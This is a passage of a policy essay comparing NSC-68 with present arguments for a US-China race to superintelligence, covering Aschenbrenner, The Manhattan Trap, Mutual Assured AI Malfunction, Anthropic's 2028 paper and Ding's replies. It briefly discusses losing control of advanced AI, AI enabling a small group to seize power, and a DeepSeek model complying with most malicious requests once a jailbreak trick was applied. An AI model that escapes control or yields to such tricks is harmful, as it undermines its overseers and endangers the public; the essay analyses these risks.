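O'Dowd opened by comparing NSC-68's forecast of 200 Soviet atomic bombs by 1954 with a Pentagon estimate that China would have 200 nuclear missiles able to reach the United States by 2025. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because by 2021 Americans had lived for decades within range of a far larger Russian arsenal. He cited Samuel Wells's critique of NSC-68, including the complaint that it analysed its options poorly. But in his chapter of counterarguments he asked only whether NSC-68 had really shaped policy and whether the Cold War resembled the present, not whether NSC-68's estimates had been right.

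The air power specialist Richard Andres drew a more military lesson in *A Call for a New NSC-68 and Goldwater Nichols Reform*, a 2025 Mitchell Institute paper. He wanted a full review of strategy, a significantly larger defence budget, and a reorganisation of the Pentagon that would return the heads of the armed services to the chain of command. He warned that continuing to try to deter China and Russia without stronger forces would "almost certainly" end in a great-power war. He credited NSC-68 with correctly predicting that the Soviet Union would collapse if it could not expand by force, and did not question its estimates of Soviet strength.

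Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, published the most recent of these appeals in June 2026. He drew three lessons from NSC-68: a strategy document can matter if it assesses the adversary clearly and guides spending for decades, military, economic and ideological competition belong together, and budgets must match ambitions. His short essay does not discuss AI or mention the dispute over Soviet strength. That dispute bears directly on his first lesson, because a document can guide spending for decades and still rest on a misjudgment of the adversary.

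He also said that NSC-68's central recommendation was to raise defence spending from $13 billion to as much as $50 billion a year. The paper contains no such figure, because Nitze deliberately left it out.

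## "Situational Awareness" and the claim that the free world must prevail

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. The Special Competitive Studies Project had listed six technologies, but he focused on one, superintelligence, meaning AI systems vastly smarter than people. He thought the United States could fall behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth and make up for it elsewhere, but must not come second in superintelligence. He did not model his case on NSC-68, but much of his reasoning was the same. He also had a financial interest in being believed. Lawfare pointed out at the time that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

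### From AGI to a decisive military advantage

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner defined AGI as a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer", and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reached that date by extrapolating three trends. The compute used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Companies were also getting more out of finished models, for example by giving them tools and time to reason. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027.

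His best guess was that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would grow 100,000-fold in those four years. The yearly rates he cited give only 10,000-fold growth. To reach the higher figure, a company would need a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he considered plausible. He acknowledged that his estimate was very uncertain and that progress might stall if companies ran out of training data.

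The next step, in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, was automating AI research. Aschenbrenner calculated that the chips available in 2027 could run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers. They would still have to wait for compute to run experiments, so research would not go a million times faster. But if they used that compute ten times as well as people did, they would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

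Aschenbrenner thought perhaps the best objection came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning, yet they add little to progress at the leading companies, probably because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them had worked on other problems and did not know the companies' methods. That may be true, but it does not show that automated researchers would use compute ten times as well, which remained a guess. Aschenbrenner allowed for delays of a year or two and still expected superintelligence by 2030.

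In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would decide wars. He compared its effect to that of the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He reasoned that if superintelligence compressed a century of military invention into a decade, a lead of two or three years would produce a similar gap in weapons.

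But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner had to claim that superintelligence could also defeat a nuclear deterrent. He imagined sensors that could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missiles, and factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. His case depends heavily on this claim, which has the least evidence behind it. Even when the United States had its nuclear lead in the 1950s, no president would risk the few Soviet bombs that might get through, so a president would have to be almost certain that superintelligence had removed that risk.

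Building a weapon in quantity and training people to use it also takes longer than inventing it. Aschenbrenner expected robots to do most of the building, but conceded that robotics might add a few years' delay. A delay that long would match the lead he was counting on, and a rival could use the time to catch up.

### A two-year lead and an offer to China

Aschenbrenner thought China could compete with the United States by building power stations faster, manufacturing less advanced but adequate chips, and stealing the best algorithms from American companies, whose security he considered dreadful. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines and never face a coup or a revolt.

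Aschenbrenner was more candid about Chinese aims than NSC-68 had been about Soviet ones. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," he wrote, referring to the Chinese Communist Party. He then listed its camps for Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong and its threats to Taiwan. Like Nitze's group, he partly inferred how a government would treat other countries from how it treated its own people. But his argument does not require a Chinese plan for world domination. If superintelligence is as powerful as he says, even a modest chance that China would abuse it is a good reason to want someone else to have it first.

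He wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years. With only two months, he thought, it would race ahead without any margin for safety, because stopping to check whether it could control its own systems would mean losing. He suggested that it might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. That pause would shrink a 24-month lead to 18 months, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

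Aschenbrenner's largest departure from NSC-68 is that he wanted a lead partly so that the United States could give some of it up, whereas Nitze's group wanted lasting military superiority. The danger in 1950 came from Soviet bombs, but much of the danger he described would come from American AI systems that Americans could not control. His plan's weakness is that nothing obliges the leading country to pause. A government that believes a few months could decide the world's future will find it very hard to give up six months, even with a two-year lead.

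Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge in order to secure the lead. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that private companies could not keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command a weapon of this kind. He presented the government project mainly as a forecast, but also called it the only sane option.

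Aschenbrenner thought the United States should seek an agreement with China only once it was clear that the United States would win. An earlier treaty would be unstable because either side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for a few months. The United States should then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. As in NSC-68, the United States would negotiate from strength, but Aschenbrenner's terms were milder because they would have left the Communist Party in power.

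He claimed that this approach had worked for nuclear weapons, when the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the nonproliferation treaty of 1968 together and both kept their arsenals, so it is a precedent for two rivals restraining everyone else. The UN plan of the 1940s is a closer precedent for an offer from the leader to its main rival, and Moscow refused it while the United States had the only atomic bombs.

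### The forecasts at the end of 2026

| Forecast | Aschenbrenner's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue above $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Reached in mid-2026 |
| AI that can do all of an AI researcher's work | 2027 | Not yet reached |
| A government-run AGI project | Late 2026 to 2028 | No merger of the leading companies |
| Intelligence explosion | 2028 or 2029 | Too early to judge |
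| Superintelligence | By 2030 | Too early to judge |

The verdict on Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast changed quickly. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do?* (Harris 2026), a review for which the AI model Claude did most of the checking, called the forecast his clearest miss because the best figure available was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached a combined $100 billion, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026).

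The forecast of AGI by 2027 has a year left and looks much more likely to come true than most people expected in 2024. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, though people still do some of the work.

His political forecasts have done worse. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted eight predictions about technology and infrastructure that had come true by May and eight others that had failed, including the merger of the companies, the trillions of dollars from Congress, the coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. Some of these verdicts are premature, since Aschenbrenner gave the government until 2028. Still, he had argued that Washington would act once the technology became impressive enough, and so far his timetable has been much more accurate for the technology than for the government's response.

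He also expected freely downloadable models to fall a couple of years behind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls this his one clear error and notes that it affects his argument about China. The best of these models are now Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones, so the United States lacks the two-year lead he considered healthy.

### Why a rival might not wait

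If superintelligence would let its owner disarm every other country, those countries have good reason to stop it before it exists. Katzke and Futerman (2024) developed this objection in full in *The Manhattan Trap*. For the sake of argument, they accepted the two assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. A Chinese government that saw the United States approaching success would then have to choose between a dangerous attack now and permanent helplessness later. It could attack data centres and chip factories with computer viruses or conventional missiles, and hope that Washington would not start a nuclear war over them.

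They found only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States hides how far it has got. This is unlikely, because the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
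- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

The last condition is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's argument, because China would know it was losing if the United States had his two-year lead. Better security would keep Chinese spies from stealing American research and erasing that lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

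Aschenbrenner warned that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and he wanted the government to defend the data centres. He also hoped his offer would persuade China not to make a last attempt at sabotage. But he planned to make the offer when American victory was clear, and China would have the most reason to strike just before then. China would also have no way to enforce an American promise of noninterference if the United States could disarm it at will.

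In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expected sabotage to begin well short of war. Eric Schmidt also founded the Special Competitive Studies Project. They were arguing against a congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They described possible responses escalating from spying to secretly spoiling a training run, then open cyberattacks, and finally missiles. They wrote that data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground would take three to five times as long. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that American data centres depend on key components made in China, many of which could be compromised.

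Hendrycks and colleagues thought this vulnerability could keep the peace, because no country would try for a monopoly on superintelligence if it expected its rivals to wreck the attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They still wanted the United States to compete in chips, weapons and ordinary uses of AI. Katzke and Futerman also distinguished a general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence, so neither paper is an argument against all competition with China.

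### How good the replies are

The history of preventive war is somewhat reassuring. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the American atomic monopoly, and the United States rejected preventive war in 1950 when its advantage was about to shrink. Hendrycks and colleagues cited Bertrand Russell's support for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union and American thinking in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack happened. A Chinese leader would have to risk war with a nuclear power over a machine that did not yet exist and might not work as claimed.

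But the atomic bomb of the 1940s could not disarm an opponent, and sabotage is much less risky than war. Hendrycks and colleagues cited Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It delayed the Iranian programme without ending it, but a delay of a few months would be well worth having if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

A rival would also probably not know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe one another's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better algorithm. This weakens the idea that mutual sabotage would keep the peace, but it does little to support Aschenbrenner's argument. A government that cannot see how close its rival is to superintelligence may wait too long or attack a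 project that posed no threat.

Aschenbrenner has a better answer to the claim that the United States need not race while China is unaware of AGI's importance. In 2024 he thought the Chinese government had not yet recognized that importance but would, and a country can sensibly build a lead before its rival starts competing. The difficulty is that he expected dramatic American progress to alert China, which would then learn what was at stake and how far behind it was at the same time.

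*Against Aschenbrenner*, also by Futerman, argues that essays like Aschenbrenner's help to create the race they describe. Nicholas Thompson had asked whether his grandfather's paper did much the same. One essay probably has little effect on Chinese policy, but Beijing would find it hard to ignore an official American project to gain what Aschenbrenner called "complete dominance".

The most important reply is that China might build superintelligence even if the United States held back. Katzke and Futerman accepted that this could make racing rational. In one of their examples, the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. A government that cared only about its own survival would then build superintelligence.

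They thought that an agreement could change this calculation, and illustrated this with a simple game. If both countries hold back, each scores 10. If both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Suppose the United States believes that China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, so on these numbers even a quite poor verification system could be good enough.

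The result depends on giving the winner of the race a score of only 2. If winning alone were worth 12, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did. Aschenbrenner would presumably rate an American victory much higher than Katzke and Futerman do. They gave two reasons besides war for rating it low:

- AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
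- The few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well.

Aschenbrenner accepted much of this. He wrote that whoever controlled superintelligence could probably overthrow the US government, and he relied on the Constitution and the military chain of command to prevent that. Those institutions have controlled nuclear weapons well, but superintelligence might let a small group govern without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

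Later writers have kept looking for a way out of the race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed a voluntary moratorium as ineffective without verification and the threat of force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

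Any such agreement would need inspectors who could recognise a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about this because training a superintelligence would take the largest data centres in the world, but they acknowledged that better algorithms could change this. In his forecast, Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms would keep improving about threefold a year. At that rate, in four years a data centre a hundredth of the size could handle a training run that needs one of the largest today.

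## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead in AI by 2028

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the leading AI companies. Anthropic, one of those companies and the maker of the Claude models, would rather have the government protect their lead over China while they go on building. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May, makes the case in roughly four steps:

1. Powerful AI will let a government repress people without relying on human enforcers, so democracies should build it first.
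2. Compute largely decides which country leads.
3. The United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation.
4. That lead would strengthen the democracies in negotiations and leave more room for safety.

### From the entente to the 2028 paper

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed much of this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, under the name "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the "carrot"). Eventually, even the worst adversaries would find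 it better to stop competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He also imagined AI advisers that would help dissidents undermine dictators and that no dictator could block.

This was close to NSC-68's hope of changing the Soviet system from within. It also made the offer unattractive to China's government, the one that mattered most, because the Chinese Communist Party could reasonably read it as an invitation to give up power.

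Amodei was more guarded in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize or keep power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and democratic governments second, and he included AI companies like his own. He wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI, but to prohibit its use for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. He also gave the lead a new purpose, as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

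The May paper does not repeat the warning about democratic governments. It also drops the "eternal 1991" and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won. Anthropic expects a continuing contest on four fronts: the quality of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's ability to stay stable while AI transforms its economy. Yet it describes 2026 as a "breakaway opportunity" and hopes to "lock in" a lead. A single year can be decisive in a continuing contest only if an early lead tends to grow, as Anthropic believes a lead in compute does.

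### Repression without human enforcers

Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, as soldiers sometimes do when told to fire on a crowd. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this limit on dictators' power. In his January essay, Amodei described systems that could read all the world's electronic communications, list everyone who disagreed with the government, and direct enough armed drones to follow every citizen.

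Anthropic's main evidence is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress ethnic minorities. This shows that AI can greatly increase what police can do, but not yet that it can replace them, since people still ran the system and made the arrests.

Anthropic argues that China's use of AI threatens other countries as well as its own citizens, because China exports surveillance tools to other autocrats and uses AI for hacking and for its armed forces. Anthropic's most concrete example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such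 a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

The lead Anthropic wants would not prevent automated repression inside China. In Anthropic's better scenario, Chinese labs match the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, and the party could then use those capabilities to repress its own citizens. Amodei acknowledged in January that an AI-enabled dictatorship may be "the default outcome within China". The lead would do more to protect people elsewhere, and would help people in China only if the democracies used it to obtain limits on how the party used AI.

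Anthropic, like NSC-68, distinguishes a people from its rulers. It expresses respect for the Chinese people and for Chinese AI researchers, and Amodei thinks ordinary Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI repression. But a chip ban cannot target only the rulers, and it applies to every Chinese lab because Anthropic assumes the party can use whatever a lab under its jurisdiction builds.

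### What the chip figures show

AI companies need compute to train models, run them for customers, and test new ideas. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in algorithms, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments. It expects this effect to grow stronger as AI models do more of the research.

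Anthropic says that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It takes these figures from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. They are his generous estimates, which assume that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle estimate for 2027 is 1 per cent.

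Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar gap and traced it mainly to a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent.

But Chinese labs also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips, so Huawei's output doesn't account for all of China's compute. Anthropic therefore gives a second estimate, credited only to "one study", that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated how far the ratio would fall if Nvidia could freely sell China its H200, a powerful but older chip. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*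 puts the existing American advantage at about tenfold.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026, on generous assumptions for Huawei | 25 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute produced in 2026, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling | 21–49 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | The same, with unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2–6.7 to 1 |
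| Anthropic | Access to compute, with tighter controls | About 11 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Total existing compute | About 10 to 1 |

Anthropic does not explain how it gets from these ratios to a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives a figure in that range. McGuire reports that compute for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, compute grows 11-fold in about 20 months, so a rival with one-eleventh as much would be about 20 months behind.

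The advantage is already around tenfold, yet Anthropic says the American lead is "at least several months". It attributes most of this mismatch to cheating. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Distillation also lets Chinese labs copy abilities they lacked the resources to develop.

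Chinese labs may also be good at research. McGuire, who supports the controls, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in everything, including new algorithms, except chips. If more compute reliably produced better algorithms, Chinese algorithms should have fallen behind by now. Anthropic also claims that most past gains in AI came from using more compute, whereas Aschenbrenner had estimated that better algorithms contributed about as much as compute. Closing the loopholes would probably lengthen the American lead, but a claim of 12 months looks easier to defend than one of 24.

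### Bargaining from a lead

Anthropic wants Congress and the administration to stop chip smuggling and the use of restricted chips abroad, and to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants them to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and to help American labs share information about them. Finally, it wants them to promote American AI abroad so that countries do not come to depend on cheaper Chinese systems.

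In the good scenario, these measures give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. In the bad one, Chinese models stay only a few months behind, the Chinese Communist Party puts them to use faster than democracies do, and Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world.

Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states, much as NSC-68 recommended building up strength before negotiating. Anthropic is more open to early talks than Nitze's group was, since it supports discussions with Chinese experts on AI safety now. But it does not say what terms it would seek, what it would offer in return, or how large a lead it would need before bargaining.

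In a footnote to his January essay, Amodei doubted that export controls could slow China for more than a few years, because it would eventually make its own chips. If so, American leverage would weaken with time, and Beijing might prefer to wait.

Beijing might also turn to sabotage instead of waiting. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to sabotage its rival's data centres, as Katzke and Futerman had warned in 2024. Anthropic calls a close race "destabilizing" and expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, but it does not consider how Beijing would see that advantage. A 12-month lead would alarm Chinese leaders less than a three-year lead, though it would also give Washington less to bargain with.

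### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied within about two weeks in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He compared Anthropic to a church and picked out seven beliefs that he thought it had not questioned.

Ding began with the deadline, joking that the technology is "always two years away from being two years away". In January 2025 Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and the new paper moved the date to 2028.

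Anthropic's defenders can answer that its forecasts were never that precise. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic gave the date as possibly 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030, a range that includes 2028. They can also point to AI's progress since then. In January 2026 Amodei cited an assessment that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50 per cent reliability. By the end of the year the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One of Ding's readers complained that he had not taken such rapid improvement seriously. The progress of 2026 is a good answer to the suggestion that powerful AI is always equally far off. Still, Ding is right that the forecast date has moved back almost as fast as time has passed, so nobody should treat 2028 as a deadline.

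The case for chip controls depends on the date. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, the controls may mainly push China to build an independent chip industry. Brookings similarly distinguishes between a world in which superintelligence is close and one in which progress levels off. Amodei would deny China chips in either case, since he thinks it will build its own industry whatever the United States does. But he estimates that the controls would gain only a few years, and those years would do little good if powerful AI arrived in the late 2030s.

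Ding's second objection is that armies and economies absorb new technologies slowly. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He expects AI to need similar reorganisation. Three engineers at OpenAI who built a product entirely from AI-written code spent every Friday for a while cleaning up poor work.

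Amodei accepts that adoption takes time, but says businesses are taking up AI much faster than any earlier technology. Anthropic's claim is convincing for hacking, because a model that finds software flaws needs no new factory or training programme. It is much less convincing for drone swarms, which have to be manufactured. Ding accepts that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the party early access to a model like Mythos, though he finds the rules ambiguous. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and points out that the Firefox work showed that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well protected.

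Slow adoption of AI would weaken both of Anthropic's scenarios. Chinese models close to the American ones would be less dangerous, and an American lead of 12 to 24 months would be worth less, because China could catch up before the United States had made much use of its lead.

Anthropic fears that China would adopt AI faster than the democracies even if its models were slightly worse. Ding thinks the evidence suggests that China would adopt it more slowly. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian and military industry. Brookings gives Anthropic's worry some support, reporting that China is taking a different approach to AI from the American race for compute. China may also adopt AI quickly for repression, even if it is slow to adopt it elsewhere, because its security agencies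 already have the cameras and the data and would not have to wait for ordinary companies to modernise.

Ding also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, one led by democracies and one shaped by authoritarian rule. He sees this as a repeat of the 1990s belief that the internet would spread democracy, except that technology is now expected to spread authoritarianism. He argues that governments that do not already want to repress their citizens will not start because they bought Chinese servers. He adds that the American and Chinese AI industries are too entangled to form rival blocs. For example, Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets its subscribers use a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

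Anthropic's scenarios leave out the middle, which hides some of the real choices. Anthropic presented them as illustrations, though, and its defenders could fairly say that a warning need not list every possibility. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes limited sales that would keep an American compute advantage of about 8 or 9 to 1. Events have also taken a middle course. American models still lead, while a House committee found that the government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a November 2026 Reuters report listed by the Council on Foreign Relations.

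### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Anthropic's safety argument is that if Chinese models are only months behind, American companies will feel pressure to release their own before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the two countries were evenly matched there would be "basically nothing" to stop either from pushing ahead.

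Anthropic also cites evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese labs often release their models for anyone to download, so users can remove any safeguards.

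Ding doubts that a large American lead would produce safer AI. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues of teams racing to build AI, in which adding teams sometimes makes the outcome safer. Anthropic's claim is about the distance between racers, so a result about their number does not fit the dispute very well. Ding's stronger point is that tighter chip controls could damage cooperation with China, especially if chips that report how they are being used prove to be a good way to verify an agreement. China would be unlikely to accept American monitoring chips after years of being denied American chips. Supporters of the controls could answer that a China with less compute would have fewer places to train a dangerous model.

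A more basic problem is that American companies are also racing one another. A two-year lead over China would leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as closely matched as before, and none of them could safely slow down alone. Amodei recognised this in January and proposed managing the domestic race through common laws and industry standards. The May paper's three policies include no such law. In his June essay, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with the government able to block a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. A lead over China could make such a law easier to pass, but a lead without the law would give the companies little reason to be careful.

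There is also some conflict between expecting a lead to compound and expecting democracies to give up some of it to be more cautious. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Anthropic expects, each month of extra caution would lose more progress than the month before. Aschenbrenner's plan had the same difficulty, and his two-year lead was at the top of Anthropic's range.

The physicist Max Tegmark had rejected the approach in October 2024, in *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's entente essay. He called the contest a "suicide race", because companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If that is true, the size of the lead hardly matters, since the winner would lose control too. He proposed that each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that met the standards, but AGI would have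 to wait until its makers could show quantitatively that they could control it.

Amodei answers that authoritarian governments would carry on if the democracies stopped, and that nobody could make them comply. He and Tegmark disagree mainly about which danger is greater, losing control of AI or living under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. But Amodei's June proposal came somewhat closer to Tegmark's. Both men compare AI to aircraft and would let a government block unsafe models, though Tegmark would also regulate the development of AGI and require much stronger proof.

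### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from nearly everything the paper recommends. Tighter controls would weaken the Chinese labs that compete with it on price, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. In an earlier article on Amodei's January essay, The Decoder reported that critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Ding adds that Anthropic is a poor judge of copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. He also notes that many of the experts who could best criticise the paper work for Anthropic or hope to.

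These are reasons to check the argument, and much of it can be checked. The main chip estimates come from outside researchers. Companies that disagree with Anthropic also have financial interests. Nvidia, for example, earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. Anthropic has also supported rules that could cost it money, including the power to block its own models. In 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum.

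Anthropic's commercial interest is a bigger concern where outsiders cannot see the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic holds the records of those exchanges, and their number does not show how much the Chinese models gained from them. Anthropic's forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead depends heavily on the size of that gain, because stopping distillation would do little to hold back labs that had mostly caught up through their own research.

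## The US government's AI race policy since 2024

Eighteen months before Anthropic asked Washington to protect an American lead in AI, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked for far more. Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. All 12 commissioners voted for the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

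The commission wanted to rely on private companies, unlike the wartime Manhattan Project, which was a secret government programme. Under its plan, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI suppliers a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that obliges manufacturers to fill defence orders first.

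The commission's definition of AGI was inconsistent, which would have made it hard to tell when the programme had succeeded. The commission described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every field of thought, but also said they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first description but not the second.

The commissioners also described China's leaders as determined to displace the United States, and said that probably no one could talk Xi Jinping out of a reckless decision. This is reason to worry about what China would do with AGI, but it is not evidence that China was close to building it.

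Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little for regulating the AI industry. The new Trump administration acted on both preferences but did not set up a national AGI project.

### Dominance in the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reprints much of the plan with comments by CNAS researchers. The plan begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." In a preamble that Computer Weekly quotes, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

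The administration did not define dominance, but it reasoned that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. This is largely a theory about market share. Aschenbrenner and the commission wanted the United States to reach AGI first, whereas under this theory the United States wins only if other countries keep using American chips, models and software. The administration's comparison to the space race fits badly, because no single achievement would settle a contest for customers the way the moon landing settled that race.

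Much of the Plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), concerns removing rules. The administration told agencies to find and repeal federal regulations that needlessly slowed AI, and ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had begun under Biden. Agencies awarding AI funding would consider whether a state's AI laws were too burdensome. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this as an attempt to achieve by other means the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Congress had just rejected.

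The administration also wanted to build faster. It complained that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid. It proposed to exempt many data centre projects from environmental reviews, open federal land to them, keep existing power stations running and connect new nuclear and geothermal plants to the grid.

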